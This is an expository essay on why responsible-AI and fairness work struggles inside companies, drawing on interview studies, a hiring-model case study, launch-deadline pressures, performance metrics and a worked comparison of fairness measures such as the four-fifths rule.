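# Why social and ethical concerns are hard to build into AI model development, and hard to teach

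## What it means to build ethics into a model, and how the practice has been studied

Socio-ethical concerns in AI development are questions about whom a model may harm, exclude or benefit, and who is responsible for its effects. A model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Companies use models to sort job applications, assess loans, recommend videos and write text, so a flaw in one model can affect many people. Efforts to find and reduce such harm are usually called responsible AI work. This work includes testing whether a model treats groups of people differently, documenting the data used to build it, and assessing its likely effects before release.

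Many technology companies have published principles that commit them to this work. It is less clear how much those principles affect the way models are built, partly because few outsiders can observe the process. Most of what researchers know comes from asking the people who build the models.

### Six stages of one model

Developers make most socio-ethical choices as part of ordinary technical steps. Suppose a company wants a model that scores job applications so that recruiters need only look at the most promising. *Problematizing the role of artificial intelligence in hiring and organizational inequalities* (Hughes, Konnikov and colleagues, 2025), a review of 212 publications, describes hiring as a gatekeeping step because people an employer rejects never get the chance to perform or to compete for promotion.

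*Hiring Algorithms* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2019) describes a real company that faced much the same decisions as the imagined one. The study is based on seven months of observation at a European multinational, which it calls MultiCo, while the company was using a new hiring model for its graduate traineeships. More than 10,000 people a year applied for 100 places. Unlike the imagined company's model, MultiCo's scored candidates on computer games rather than written applications.

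The team begins by choosing the problem. It has to turn "find good applicants" into something a computer can predict, such as who will earn high appraisal scores, who will stay three years, or whom the recruiters would have picked by hand. Each target favours somewhat different people, so the team is making a socio-ethical choice about what counts as a good employee. MultiCo chose resemblance to its current top performers. The team also has to decide what the scores are for. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), a survey of the field, places tools that score CVs mainly in "sourcing", where an employer gathers a pool of candidates, but employers may also use them for screening. A low score makes an applicant less visible in sourcing and may lead to rejection in screening.

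The team next collects past cases and labels each one with the answer the model should learn. In doing so, it chooses whose record represents success. MultiCo asked more than 350 trainee candidates and 40 top-performing employees, identified by their appraisal scores, to play the games and record video interviews. Those 40 people represented success in a company of almost 200,000. If managers had rated some groups too harshly in the past, the labels would carry that bias into the model. Data can also expose human bias. MultiCo's staff believed theirs had, because assessors tended to choose extraverts, while the top performers were less extraverted than the average employee.

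In training, software adjusts the model until its outputs fit the labels as well as possible. Someone must also choose the type of model. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, says this choice often involves a dilemma, because the most accurate model may be one whose decisions nobody can examine. For the job-screening model, the choice is how much accuracy to give up so that a rejected applicant can get a reason. A company that rents a general language model leaves most of this stage to its supplier.

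Evaluators must choose which failures to look for. If 600 men and 400 women apply for a job and a model passes 120 men and 48 women, the pass rates are 20 and 12 per cent. The team will see this gap only if it compares the sexes. Equal pass rates would not prove that the model selects well, since a lottery that passed 20 per cent of each group would also produce them. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) therefore tests language models for both fairness and validity (whether the selection tracks fitness for the job), and cites outside evaluations that found that hiring systems in real use fell short on both.

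When a model is released, the company decides how much its scores affect decisions about people. MultiCo's model gave each candidate a percentage match with the top-performer profile, and the human resources (HR) staff set a threshold for rejection. HR also had a recruiter make each selection by hand, and it ignored the model's scores for the video interviews because it did not yet trust them.

Monitoring, the last stage, involves deciding whose complaints count as evidence of a fault in the model. After MultiCo's launch, HR staff did not keep to their own threshold, managers overruled the model's assessments, and candidates complained or tried to game the tests. The data scientists blamed the users. In the job-screening example, monitoring would miss wrongly rejected candidates, because the company never learns how they would have done.

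In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) sorted the sources of harm into six categories that cover the process from data creation onward. They argued that "biased data" covers too many different problems to be a useful diagnosis. A team that fixes its dataset may still have chosen the wrong target or set a threshold carelessly.

### A claim in three parts

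Morales-Navarro, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Building to Understand*, combine several research groups' partial explanations of why builders seldom treat these everyday choices as socio-ethical ones. They write that even among experts, "ethics and societal considerations are often perceived as personal endeavors or as obstacles" in organisations that prize efficiency, speed and innovation. Model designers also often "lack the necessary infrastructure and support".

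An engineer on the job-screening project who wants to compare pass rates for men and women could meet all three difficulties:

- Ethics as an obstacle: the comparison takes two weeks, and the launch is in one.
- Missing infrastructure: the company has no record of applicants' sex, no agreed test, and no staff hours set aside for the work.
- Ethics as a personal matter: the comparison happens only because this engineer cares about it, and it stops when she changes jobs.

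Morales-Navarro and colleagues extend the claim to learners, writing that young people often encounter model building as a "value-neutral and strictly technical" activity. Both claims come from the background section of their paper, where they summarise earlier work. Their own findings concern a workshop with sixteen teenagers, so support for the claim about companies has to come from the works they cite, chiefly three interview studies.

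The wording about obstacles and personal endeavours goes back to Avnoon, Kotliar and Rivnai-Bahir (2024), who interviewed 60 Israeli data scientists for *Contextualizing the ethics of algorithms*. They found three "moral logics", but the later summary omits the third, ethics as a commodity. They trace all three to the techno-libertarian culture of engineering, the parent profession of data science. This explanation points to a different remedy from one that blames employers' deadlines. Education might change an attitude that comes with the profession, but if the attitude comes from what employers reward, graduates with better training would soon face the same obstacles.

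That passage cites one study for the part about infrastructure. In *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact*, Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2024) interviewed 25 researchers with experience at 12 technology companies, and also reported a culture that puts innovation and speed first. Their participants publish scientific papers and are not part of the product teams (the engineers and managers who build and release a product). Several of them thought product teams should be responsible for harm. In the third work, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) conducted 25 interviews, mostly with employees whose job is to bring ethics into other teams' products. The three works together include 110 interviews across three rather different occupations, which is too few to justify the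 word "often", though enough to take the claim seriously.

### What the wider evidence consists of

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in companies. The reviewers started with 45 papers they already knew, searched computing databases and several broader ones, and then followed citations in both directions until they found no new papers. They excluded papers that tested a tool without involving practitioners, and papers that dealt only with public-sector developers, academics or users. The oldest study dates from 2019, and the search ended in August 2025. More than half of the papers, 86, appeared in 2023 and 2024.

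The field is small, and to some extent its researchers are reviewing their own work. All nine reviewers had published papers that met their own criteria, five work at Microsoft Research, and three also conducted the interviews with industry researchers described above.

The methods they counted lean heavily towards conversation. Some papers used more than one method, so the rows overlap.

| Method | Papers | Average number of participants |
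|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 106 | 27 |
| Surveys | 28 | 201 |
| Workshops | 26 | 12 |
| Contextual inquiry (questioning people as they work) | 3 | not given |
| Controlled experiments | 2 | not given |

There are only two controlled experiments, which matters when a study reports that one thing causes another. To show that tight deadlines cause teams to skip fairness tests, a researcher would have to vary the deadlines or find a setting where something else had varied them. Interviewees can only say that they think deadlines were the reason, though they may well be right.

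The research is also limited geographically. Only nine of the 161 papers included participants from Asia. The review gives inconsistent figures for the United States. In one passage, about 80 per cent of papers (130 of 161) had American participants. In another, 38.42 per cent did, and 14.21 per cent had participants from the United Kingdom. The second pair of figures looks like a mistake. The review counts 73 papers with authors based in the United States and roughly 27 with authors in the United Kingdom, which are exactly 38.42 and 14.21 per cent of 190. This arithmetic suggests that the percentages may describe where the authors worked, not where the participants did. Until the reviewers clarify the figures, it is safe to say only that Americans are the largest group.

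Interviews and surveys are self-reports. They are good evidence of what people believe, the reasons they give, and how they see their company's procedures. They are weaker evidence of what those people did, and they can hardly show whether attention to ethics changed the finished model.

The word "ethics" also makes the practice harder to study. According to the article in Communications of the ACM, many data scientists who weigh accuracy against explainability describe this as being good at their job rather than as ethics, so an interviewer who asks about ethics may miss some of what they do. Researchers can also say they consider harm to society when they mean something else. When Deng and colleagues asked 25 industry researchers about harm to society from their research, all but two confused it with research integrity or the protection of study participants. One gave participants' privacy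 as an example and saw the difference only after the interviewers explained it, so a questionnaire would probably have counted that researcher as considering harm to society.

Interview findings also depend on who agrees to talk. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get their 25 interviews, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. This could bias the results in either direction, because the people with the worst experiences may be unable to discuss them, or frustrated people may be the most willing to speak.

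The review's totals call for similar caution. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Many research teams heard this complaint over six years, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to one firm or one set of interviewers. But the total doesn't show that three in four companies do this. Studies of this kind usually conceal employers' names, so readers can't tell whether a dozen papers draw on the same few firms. Participants are also easier to find in large firms, and ten of the 12 companies in the interviews with industry researchers had at least 25,000 employees. Finally, a paper can count toward the total because some of its participants raised the problem, even if their colleagues disagreed.

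A few researchers have looked at the work more directly. Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman logged 726 hours of observation at MultiCo, including 110 meetings and 27 selection events, and conducted 50 formal and informal interviews. Before the model arrived, staff appeared to agree that fairness meant keeping personal bias out of decisions. Disagreements surfaced only when people had to act on the model's scores. HR staff doubted that the model represented candidates properly, candidates questioned its accuracy, and the data scientists objected to the human overrides that HR had introduced as a safeguard. Researchers who had only interviewed staff a year before launch would most likely have recorded a consensus. For *When the Machine Meets the Expert*, the same three researchers later followed developers for two years as they built a hiring system. Both studies are detailed, but each covers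 only one organisation.

Another approach is to study the records people leave as they work. Berman (2023), in *Machine Learning practices and infrastructures*, analysed 21,555 questions from the Stack Exchange forums about machine learning and computational notebooks, the documents in which many data scientists write and run their code. In these questions, notebooks were used mostly to prepare data and to train and evaluate models. Berman argues that they help to obscure other matters, such as where a dataset came from. Forum questions do not depend on anyone's memory or tact, but they show where people got stuck and seldom why they made a choice.

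Most of the 161 papers concern predictive systems like the job-screening model, and few concern newer generative AI, which produces text or images. Deng and colleagues leave open whether the findings apply to the laboratories that build the largest models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and call for long-term observation there.

### Awareness, knowledge and attitudes

Within these limits, the review finds a change over time. Studies published between 2019 and 2022 often found developers who had not considered fairness or explainability relevant to their work, and a few who believed their work raised no such issues. In more recent studies, practitioners are more often able to explain why responsible AI matters, even when it is not part of their job.

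A 2024 survey by Oldfield and colleagues found that a larger share of respondents considered fairness important than in a 2019 survey, but the two surveys differed in design and in whom they reached. A study by Vaast offers a stronger comparison because it returned in 2023 to the same 26 practitioners who had been interviewed in 2020. They described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as an important issue. But this is their perception of a shift, and after three years of hearing about AI ethics in the news, they may also have learned which answers sound good.

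The review distinguishes awareness, knowledge and attitudes, which are easy to confuse. Awareness means recognising that responsible AI exists, is important and concerns the organisation. Knowledge means having the skills and training to deal with a problem. Attitudes are how much people and organisations value the principles of responsible AI when these compete with goals such as speed to market or a model's accuracy. The engineer on the job-screening project is aware if she realises that the model could disadvantage women. She has knowledge if she can choose a suitable test and interpret the result. If the test would delay the launch, the company shows its attitude by whether it runs the test anyway.

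Awareness has clearly grown, but more than 120 of the papers, from across the whole period, find that even practitioners with responsible AI duties often lack the expertise for them. The reviewers also caution that people who recognise a value in principle do not always put it first in daily work. The three-part claim is compatible with greater awareness because none of its parts requires builders to be ignorant of the issue.

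Awareness also varies by region. Studies of European practitioners consistently report high awareness, and participants frequently mention the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. Several studies of Asian practitioners describe more enthusiasm for technical progress and less concern about harm, but the evidence is thin, with nine papers for the whole continent. In four surveys that asked practitioners to rank the concerns, privacy always came first, which the reviewers connect with the laws that already protect it. Fairness ranked relatively high in two of the surveys and lower in the other two.

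## Launch deadlines and who decides what ships

An engineer can seldom decide on her own to run a test that would delay a launch, because senior managers set the launch date and a product manager decides what her team works on and in what order. In interviews, ethics workers (employees who try to bring responsible AI work into other teams' products) describe a recurring pattern in large technology companies. Once the date is set, product managers divide the available time and staff among the tasks the launch requires. The team consults an ethics worker only after it has trained the model, when most changes have become expensive, so it puts the concern off until after the launch.

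Suppose the team building the job-screening model has twelve weeks. It spends six weeks choosing a target and labelling past applications, then three weeks training the model. An ethics worker arrives in week ten and finds that the model passes 20 per cent of men and 12 per cent of women, because the labels come from managers' old ratings. Relabelling and retraining would take about as long as the first time, but less than three weeks remain. If she had questioned the ratings in week two, the team could have chosen different labels before labelling any applications. But she could not have measured the gap that early, because the model had not been trained yet.

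### Who controls the time and the staff

Much of this account comes from 25 interviews by Ali and colleagues, who started with a list of 85 professionals and then followed referrals and LinkedIn's suggestions. One researcher conducted all the interviews, which lasted 30 to 70 minutes each. Four participants worked in machine learning but had no responsible AI role; they were included because ethics workers have to persuade people like them. The team also spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics. Because these events were not product meetings, the study's evidence about launch negotiations comes mostly from ethics workers' memories of them.

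Participants said product managers held the power because they bring together the people and money a product needs. One participant said an ethics worker might have to ask for funds to collect a new dataset or relabel an old one, and for staff hours to evaluate fairness. When the company had set nothing aside for this work, some ethics workers tried to persuade the product team to pay from its own budget. They met resistance when a recommendation was likely to delay the launch. Sam, who had left a large technology company for a non-profit, remembered teams answering, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

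Participants said that leadership, not product managers, set launch timelines, and did so to beat investors' expectations. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparative case study of major AI organisations, puts more weight on competition between companies, which it argues can sideline ethical concerns even where a firm promotes responsible governance. In either case, product managers have more say over how the team uses its time than over the deadline. Ethics workers therefore wanted leadership to make early reviews compulsory and to let them require changes before a launch. Morgan, a former ethics worker, said that sometimes no vice-president would defend the team for getting in the way of a launch, because executives had no incentive to do so.

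One interviewee outside responsible AI, a director referred to as Siva, had never consulted his company's fairness team and bristled at the question. He said that small teams could not audit every product, and that each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. He denied ever noticing an ethics or fairness problem around a launch, explaining that in a well-managed company "issues like that rarely surface". Academics had repeatedly criticised the company, including his part of it, for racial bias in its algorithms. This suggests that the launch reviews he relied on were missing bias or not checking for it, though it doesn't prove that his own products were at fault.

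Some product managers may not know there is anyone to consult. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six acquaintances are far too few to estimate how common this is, and the researchers leave the question to future work.

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, found a similar imbalance. Between February and July 2023, they interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies, or had done so within the previous three years. One was an applied scientist whose team had to reduce the risks of a major new product. The team was told, "You have 3 months before we ship", and also that what it found or thought did not matter. The company already had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures,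 so the problem is not limited to firms without them.

Responsible AI teams are short of staff as well as time. In many of the studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues, practitioners describe these teams as severely understaffed. Companies assign software engineers and data scientists to core model development first, leaving few for fairness testing. They also employ too few designers and policy specialists for responsible AI work, and those jobs are often insecure. Even senior people with responsible AI duties often direct new hires towards products. Studies from 2024 and 2025 record some improvement, as companies have created dedicated roles, but practitioners still report that responsible AI work has far fewer staff than ordinary development.

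Ethics workers also have to work within timetables and budgets that product teams set. In two studies the review covers, led by Lancaster in 2024 and Smith in 2025, participants said they had time for only superficial bias checks on systems.

### Frequent reorganisation

Many technology companies develop software in short cycles, a style known as Agile, and some also reorganise their teams often. Several participants in the study by Ali and colleagues said these reorganisations made ethics work harder. James, a doctoral student, had three bosses during a three-month internship and couldn't find out what earlier staff had learned or which projects they had tried.

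Participants in *Minimum Viable Ethics* said that reorganisations were stressful for product teams too, but ethics workers probably lose more. A product manager who moves to a new team arrives with formal authority over it, whereas an ethics worker has to start persuading people again. Sixteen of the 26 participants said they needed to build relationships with product teams, often because no formal rule required those teams to share their plans. The ethics teams were also at risk. Several participants were laid off before or after their interviews, and others worried that executives would treat their work as optional in an economic downturn.

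### Late and early consultation

Participants in the study by Ali and colleagues had good experiences when teams consulted them while still deciding what to build. More often, teams came to them near the end, for example between training and release, which left little time to correct the model before the deadline, if it could be corrected at all. Several participants described a problem where the right solution was to leave AI out of the feature, but a team is unlikely to accept that advice about a model it has just finished.

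Gabriel, an ethics worker with a background in philosophy, thought that most of product teams' anger about delays would go away if they came to ethics review earlier, and wondered why they came so late. Ali and colleagues suggest that companies treat product innovation as their core task and ethics as a response to outside pressure, and so keep the two apart. Ahlawat and colleagues report more practical reasons. Product teams usually work towards goals two weeks to three months away, while ethics teams want to plan much further ahead. One participant said that companies sometimes keep release dates secret even from the ethics team, which then can't know when to step in.

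Some ethics workers have adapted to joining projects late. One participant in *Minimum Viable Ethics* focused on fixes that a team could still make at the end, and spent less time recommending slower ones such as new data. This is a sensible way to get something done, but the company may then hear fewer requests for deeper changes and conclude that it needs fewer such changes.

Late fixes can also be poor. Before public demonstrations of new products, staff at one company blocked a list of terms across the whole firm, which broke other systems. Another participant guessed that product teams would choose this kind of quick fix nine times out of ten if nobody from responsible AI was involved. Two participants who worked on generative AI said their companies had known before release about certain problems that later dominated the news.

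Teams sometimes postpone a fix but still plan to make it. Four participants had agreed with product teams to spread fixes over several releases. At companies with formal release procedures, the most serious changes had to be made before launch, and those that would take longer received a lower priority. However, Ahlawat and colleagues warn that teams are likely to keep postponing ethics work if it is not among their formal goals. The study does not count how many of the promised fixes were made.

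No one appears to have counted how many products were launched despite ethical concerns. Stanford HAI's *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), a policy brief that summarises the study by Ali and colleagues, states that companies often release such products. The study itself states only that interventions that might have stalled a launch were at risk of going unaddressed, a more cautious claim that its 25 interviews can support.

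More recent work suggests that some teams now consider fairness earlier. Research from 2019 found that teams often neglected it when they formulated the problem a model was to solve. The review by Deng and colleagues cites five later studies in which many teams, at that same stage, examined their training data for bias and considered the likely effects on marginalised groups. Interview studies can't show, though, how common it is for teams to start early or late.

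### How much the studies agree

Despite these improvements, the complaint that companies give responsible AI work a low priority appears in the review's studies from the earliest to those published in 2025. Many of the studies also report that leaders push back when responsible AI work would cost money or delay a launch. For *Beyond the Algorithm*, a doctoral dissertation on AI bias, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine practitioners and again found organisations that put speed and efficiency before ethical reflection. Participants said they had to justify attention to fairness in workplaces driven by deadlines, budgets and performance metrics, and that good intentions weakened over rapid development cycles. In *Understanding AI and power*, an interview study of practitioners from several world regions, a researcher in West Africa described having to be "a responsible and irresponsible developer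 at the same time".

Some of this agreement may come from how researchers ask their questions. Ali and colleagues told participants the study was interested in organisational barriers to AI ethics. The interview guide for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers and generative AI, includes a follow-up question about how business pressures "such as speed to market" affect responsible development. People who hear that question will probably mention speed, whether or not it was their main difficulty. The samples may also overlap, because Ali and colleagues and Ahlawat and colleagues both recruited mainly ethics workers, partly through LinkedIn, within about a year of each other. Still, neither problem is likely to fully explain such a widespread complaint.

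### What gets a change into a product

Ethics workers sometimes succeed in changing products. In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, they reported the most success when they could present a concern as a legal risk, a product defect or a response to a crisis.

Legal risk was the most effective argument. Half of the 26 participants took guidance from legal and policy staff or set their priorities partly by what regulators might do. One said that if a single lawyer called something a legal requirement, it would override any amount of disagreement among executives. Some companies had created teams to document models or make ad delivery fairer because existing or expected laws required it.

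In the argument from quality, an ethical problem is a fault that customers will notice. If a language model invents facts or produces abuse, for example, fewer businesses will want to use it. Five participants said they deliberately made a business case to win over product teams, while eight seemed to sincerely believe that an ethical product is one that works consistently for everybody. Kate, an ethics worker in the study by Ali and colleagues, very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product.

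Companies temporarily give ethics teams more control during a crisis, such as bad publicity or an election when false information may spread. The work done in these periods can continue afterward. For example, one engineer developed a way to distinguish types of sensitive content during high-risk periods, which led to a broader project on sensitive content.

The paper's title is a play on "minimum viable product", the most basic version of a product that a company can release. Ahlawat and colleagues argue that the ethics secured through these arguments is similarly basic, because concerns that fit none of them rarely lead to action. A product manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to proceed with work that carried no legal risk in the near or medium term and would seriously harm the product. Problems that affect few users are also unlikely to be addressed. When an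 engineer wanted to promote better local content about civic life, the product team objected that the category was too small to improve the main metrics by which the company judged the team.

Arguments based on quality and legal risk can lead to new harm. One participant described decisions to block or alter model outputs that contained certain terms for social identities. This protects the company from embarrassing outputs, but it also erases the people those terms describe.

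These findings show which arguments ethics workers believe in. They are weaker evidence of what persuaded product teams, because many participants admitted they had little insight into how those teams made their final decisions. Participants also had far more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. Fixes often disrupt a product team's goals, but measurement need not. A company could therefore add a lot of fairness testing without changing much of what it releases.

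### Start-ups and large firms

The evidence so far comes mostly from large companies. The employers in the study by Ali and colleagues had about 6,000 staff or more, and the smallest company in *Minimum Viable Ethics* had around 300. Start-ups have shorter chains of command, and a founder may set the launch date, manage the product and negotiate with investors. Ethical changes could be easier to make at a start-up because there are fewer people to persuade, or harder because the company may run out of money.

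The review by Deng and colleagues concludes that addressing ethical concerns is harder for start-ups than for large firms. Start-ups recognise the importance of checking their models for bias, but the pressure to survive leaves little time for it, and they lack the dedicated teams of large firms. The review cites six papers for this. One appears to be *German AI Start-Ups and "AI Ethics"* (Sloane and Zakrzewski, 2022), which starts from the premise that start-ups face the same regulatory pressure as large organisations with far fewer resources, though the findings from its 64 interviews are more mixed.

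In the German start-ups, ethics often served a business need. One company, which used computer vision to improve industrial production, let employees score each prospective client or project for ethical concerns. Using thresholds set in advance, it accepted those with low average scores, sent doubtful cases to a three-person ethics council, and had senior managers reject the extreme ones. Employees had asked for a way to refuse military work. The founder explained that the company could not pay high salaries, so it had to offer young recruits something else, including a real say in decisions.

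Here ethics helped the company hire people, and the decision came before anyone had built anything, when it was easiest to make. But a vote on clients does not test whether a model treats people fairly, and the founders still effectively made each decision. The sample also probably makes start-ups look better than they are. Participants volunteered, almost two thirds were founders or co-founders, and Sloane and Zakrzewski warn that companies already interested in ethics were more likely to take part.

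A small Finnish study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019), allows a more direct comparison of small and large companies. It was based on interviews with six people at five companies, two with fewer than 25 employees and one with more than 100,000. All six called ethics useful to their organisation, but whatever the size of their company, they answered no when asked whether their AI development practices took it into account. With only one or two interviewees per company, the study could easily have missed practices elsewhere in the larger ones. It also predates most of the dedicated ethics roles that later research describes.

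The same group then surveyed 211 software companies, about half of which developed AI. *The Current State of Industrial Practice in Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2020) reports that the AI companies answered much like the others and that published ethics guidelines seemed to have had little effect on practice. It advises companies to make product owners, who manage a development team's list of tasks, responsible for adding ethical requirements to that list. This would suit a firm of any size because it needs no separate ethics team, but the same person would be responsible for both the ethical requirements and the schedule.

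Start-ups probably have less time and staff for responsible AI work, but it is much less certain that they care less about it or do it worse. Large firms have more people for the work, but also more layers of management in which a recommendation can get lost.

### Whether ethics is an obstacle

The interviews with ethics workers support a narrower claim than the summary by Morales-Navarro and colleagues, which says that people in companies often perceive ethics as an obstacle. Ethics workers told Ali and colleagues that product teams were by and large agreeable. Kate said that everyone she approached was happy to help, and even Sam, whose colleagues had no time before the launch, said that nobody was antagonistic. But some team members became defensive, and others treated the work as somebody else's problem. In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, a few product teams resented outsiders who told them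 what was right for their own product. Participants also described teams that had been willing to cooperate but stopped because of the delay when the pressure to release products grew.

The friendly reception is some evidence that deadlines are to blame, rather than the engineering culture to which Avnoon and colleagues trace the attitude. The evidence is weak because agreeing with a colleague is easy until there is work to do, and because ethics workers tended to spend their time with the teams that cared and sometimes gave up on the others.

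Few product managers appear in these studies, but they have a reasonable case: a delay postpones benefits as well as harms. MultiCo's staff, for example, believed that their human assessors had favoured extraverts. If a new model is fairer than the people it replaces, each month of delay leaves applicants with the worse process. Some ethics workers accept this reasoning. The applied scientist with three months before the launch was frustrated when product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but said of their having the final say that "ultimately this is the right way for it to be done", because a model also has to benefit its users and be affordable to run. Others preferred to release a product as an experiment and see how people used it, since no review can anticipate every harm.

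The strength of this case depends on the product. A consultant interviewed by Ali and colleagues complained that heavy investment lets companies release products that aren't really needed, such as systems for better advertising. The public would lose very little if one of those were delayed. Existing launch reviews don't settle the matter unless they look for the harm in question, though Siva seemed to think they were enough.

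Ethics workers also reply that early consultation would avoid much of the delay. This is plausible, but the evidence is participants' experience, and none of these studies measured the time or effort involved. Teams that seek advice early are probably more willing to follow it, so their projects might have gone smoothly anyway. Early consultation also takes time from understaffed ethics teams, some of it for products that will never launch, and it can't reveal faults that appear only in a trained model. The argument is strongest for decisions about what to predict, whose judgements to use as labels and whether to use AI at all, because changing any of these later means repeating most of the work that followed.

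## Performance metrics and rewards

Product managers protect launch dates partly because a launch can improve the headline metric by which their company judges their team, such as revenue or monthly users. Technology companies often call this a "North Star" metric and divide it into smaller targets for each team. Ethics workers told Ali and colleagues that these metrics were central to their negotiations with product teams.

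Suppose the company building the job-screening model judges the team by how many hours of work the model saves recruiters. The team reports this figure every quarter, and its manager cites it when asking for more staff. An engineer who raises it by 3 per cent can use that in her case for promotion. If she instead spends two weeks finding out that the model overlooks qualified women, she delays the saving, and the quarterly report doesn't record the harm she prevented.

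Ali and colleagues describe much the same incentives. They conclude that companies were likely to evaluate individuals on their contributions to headline metrics, so employees who delayed a product to look into an ethical concern put their promotions at risk. Dave, who worked in trust and safety (the department that deals with abuse of a company's products), said that however much people want to do a good job, "quarterly goals will get in the way". Someone had told him early on that everything would change if the chief executive made ethics or fairness a headline metric. These accounts are ethics workers' impressions, and the researchers did not examine promotion records.

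### Visible gains and unmeasured harm

Small gains are easy to see at companies that run A/B tests, which give random groups of users different versions of a product and compare how they behave. James, the intern who had three bosses in three months, described a company that constantly tested its platform and even rearranged its teams whenever a change seemed likely to improve the metrics a little. Harm is harder to detect because it may take months to appear, can fall on people who never use the product, and usually has several possible causes.

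James's employer depended on engagement, the time and attention that users give a platform. His job was to measure the merits of adding friction, or features that slow users down. His team had to find evidence linking the platform to real-world harm that was concrete enough to convince the company it would lose more money without friction than with it. He saw no such evidence while he was there, and compared the task to predicting the future. The company's data systems were also poorly suited to the work. Without proof, the company went on favouring products that increased engagement, and nobody seems to have asked for similar proof that more engagement was harmless.

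One internship can't show how common this is, but several participants described pressure to supply numbers. Some were trying to define a metric for fairness or ethics because companies rewarded work based on metrics. Ali and colleagues object that ethics workers spent time trying to measure a goal that might not be measurable, when they could have introduced practices likely to help.

### A manager's calculation

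A manager can have a financial reason to launch a harmful product even when someone has measured the harm. Suppose that delaying the launch to fix the job-screening model would cost the company $200,000 and prevent all of the harm. Launching now would carry a one in ten chance of $5 million in harm, or an expected harm of $500,000. The company would bear $100,000 of that expected harm through lawsuits and lost business, and rejected applicants and others would bear the rest.

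| Who pays | Cost of delaying | Expected cost of launching now |
|---|---|---|
| The company | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Everyone else | $0 | $400,000 |
| Total | $200,000 | $500,000 |

Launching now leaves the company $100,000 better off and society as a whole $300,000 worse off. The manager could choose to launch without being careless or hostile to ethics, by counting only the costs her employer counts. James's team would have failed here even with perfect evidence, because the company really would lose less money by launching.

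The company would have a financial reason to delay if it bore more than 40 per cent of the harm, or if the fix cost less than $100,000. If the delay also postponed benefits to applicants worth $300,000, delaying would cost society as much as launching.

The manager's incentives are probably more lopsided than the table shows. She knows the cost of delay fairly precisely, but the expected harm is a guess, and if nobody has estimated it, she is likely to enter it as zero. Her bonus may depend on this quarter's launch, while any lawsuit could come years later, with its cost charged to another department's budget.

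### Which fairness threshold to meet

When ethics workers introduced fairness toolkits (software that compares a model's results across groups), engineers wanted to know what score they had to reach. One participant remembered them asking, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" People who work to targets naturally ask this, but Ali and colleagues write that the question often had no clear answer in law or ethics. The answer also depends on which measure the engineers use.

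Suppose a version of the job-screening model assesses 1,000 applicants from two groups, and that half of each group is qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Qualified applicants | 300 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 255 | 130 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 45 | 30 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 85% | 65% |

The model classifies 810 people correctly, selecting 385 qualified applicants and rejecting 425 unqualified ones. Its overall accuracy is therefore 81 per cent, but this figure does not show whether the results differ between the groups.

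The selection rate is the number of people selected divided by the number who applied. Group B's rate is 0.8 times group A's, which just meets the "four-fifths" rule of thumb used in the United States. The model does much worse for group B on the true positive rate, which is the number of qualified people selected divided by the number of qualified people who applied. It misses 70 of the 200 qualified people in group B and 45 of the 300 in group A, so the rates are 65% and 85%. An engineer whose target is equal true positive rates has to explain that gap of 20 percentage points, but one whose target is the four-fifths ratio can report a pass and stop work.

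The choice between these measures is ethical because it depends on what the company thinks it owes applicants. Comparing selection rates requires no judgement about who is qualified, so it can expose a model that has learned from biased ratings. But a team can improve the ratio without selecting any more qualified people. If the model selected 40 more people from group B, both groups would have a selection rate of 50 per cent. If all 40 were unqualified, the model would still miss the same 70 qualified people, and its accuracy would fall to 77 per cent. If all 40 were qualified, both groups would have a true positive rate of 85 per cent, and accuracy would rise to 85 per cent.

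True positive rates show how the model treats people who could do the job, but they are only as reliable as the company's record of who is qualified. If managers have underrated group B for years, some of group B's 200 applicants recorded as unqualified are actually qualified, and the calculation counts their rejection as correct.

The measures can also conflict. Suppose only 120 people in group B were qualified, and the model selected 85 per cent of qualified applicants and 15 per cent of unqualified ones in both groups. It would select 36 per cent of group B and 50 per cent of group A, a ratio of 0.72. A team that wanted equal true positive rates could keep this model, but a team that wanted to meet the four-fifths rule would have to change it. Which team is right depends partly on why fewer people in group B are qualified and whether the employer has any duty to make up for that, and a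 more accurate model would not settle either question.

After launch, the company can calculate selection rates immediately, but calculating true positive rates would require a separate study of the applicants it rejected. So a company that manages by metrics will probably watch the selection rates.

### The legal standing of the four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Officials generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact, a disproportionate effect on one group, if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. The rule has never been a complete legal test, because an employer can defend a lower ratio by showing that its procedure is related to the job, and officials can still object to a higher one.

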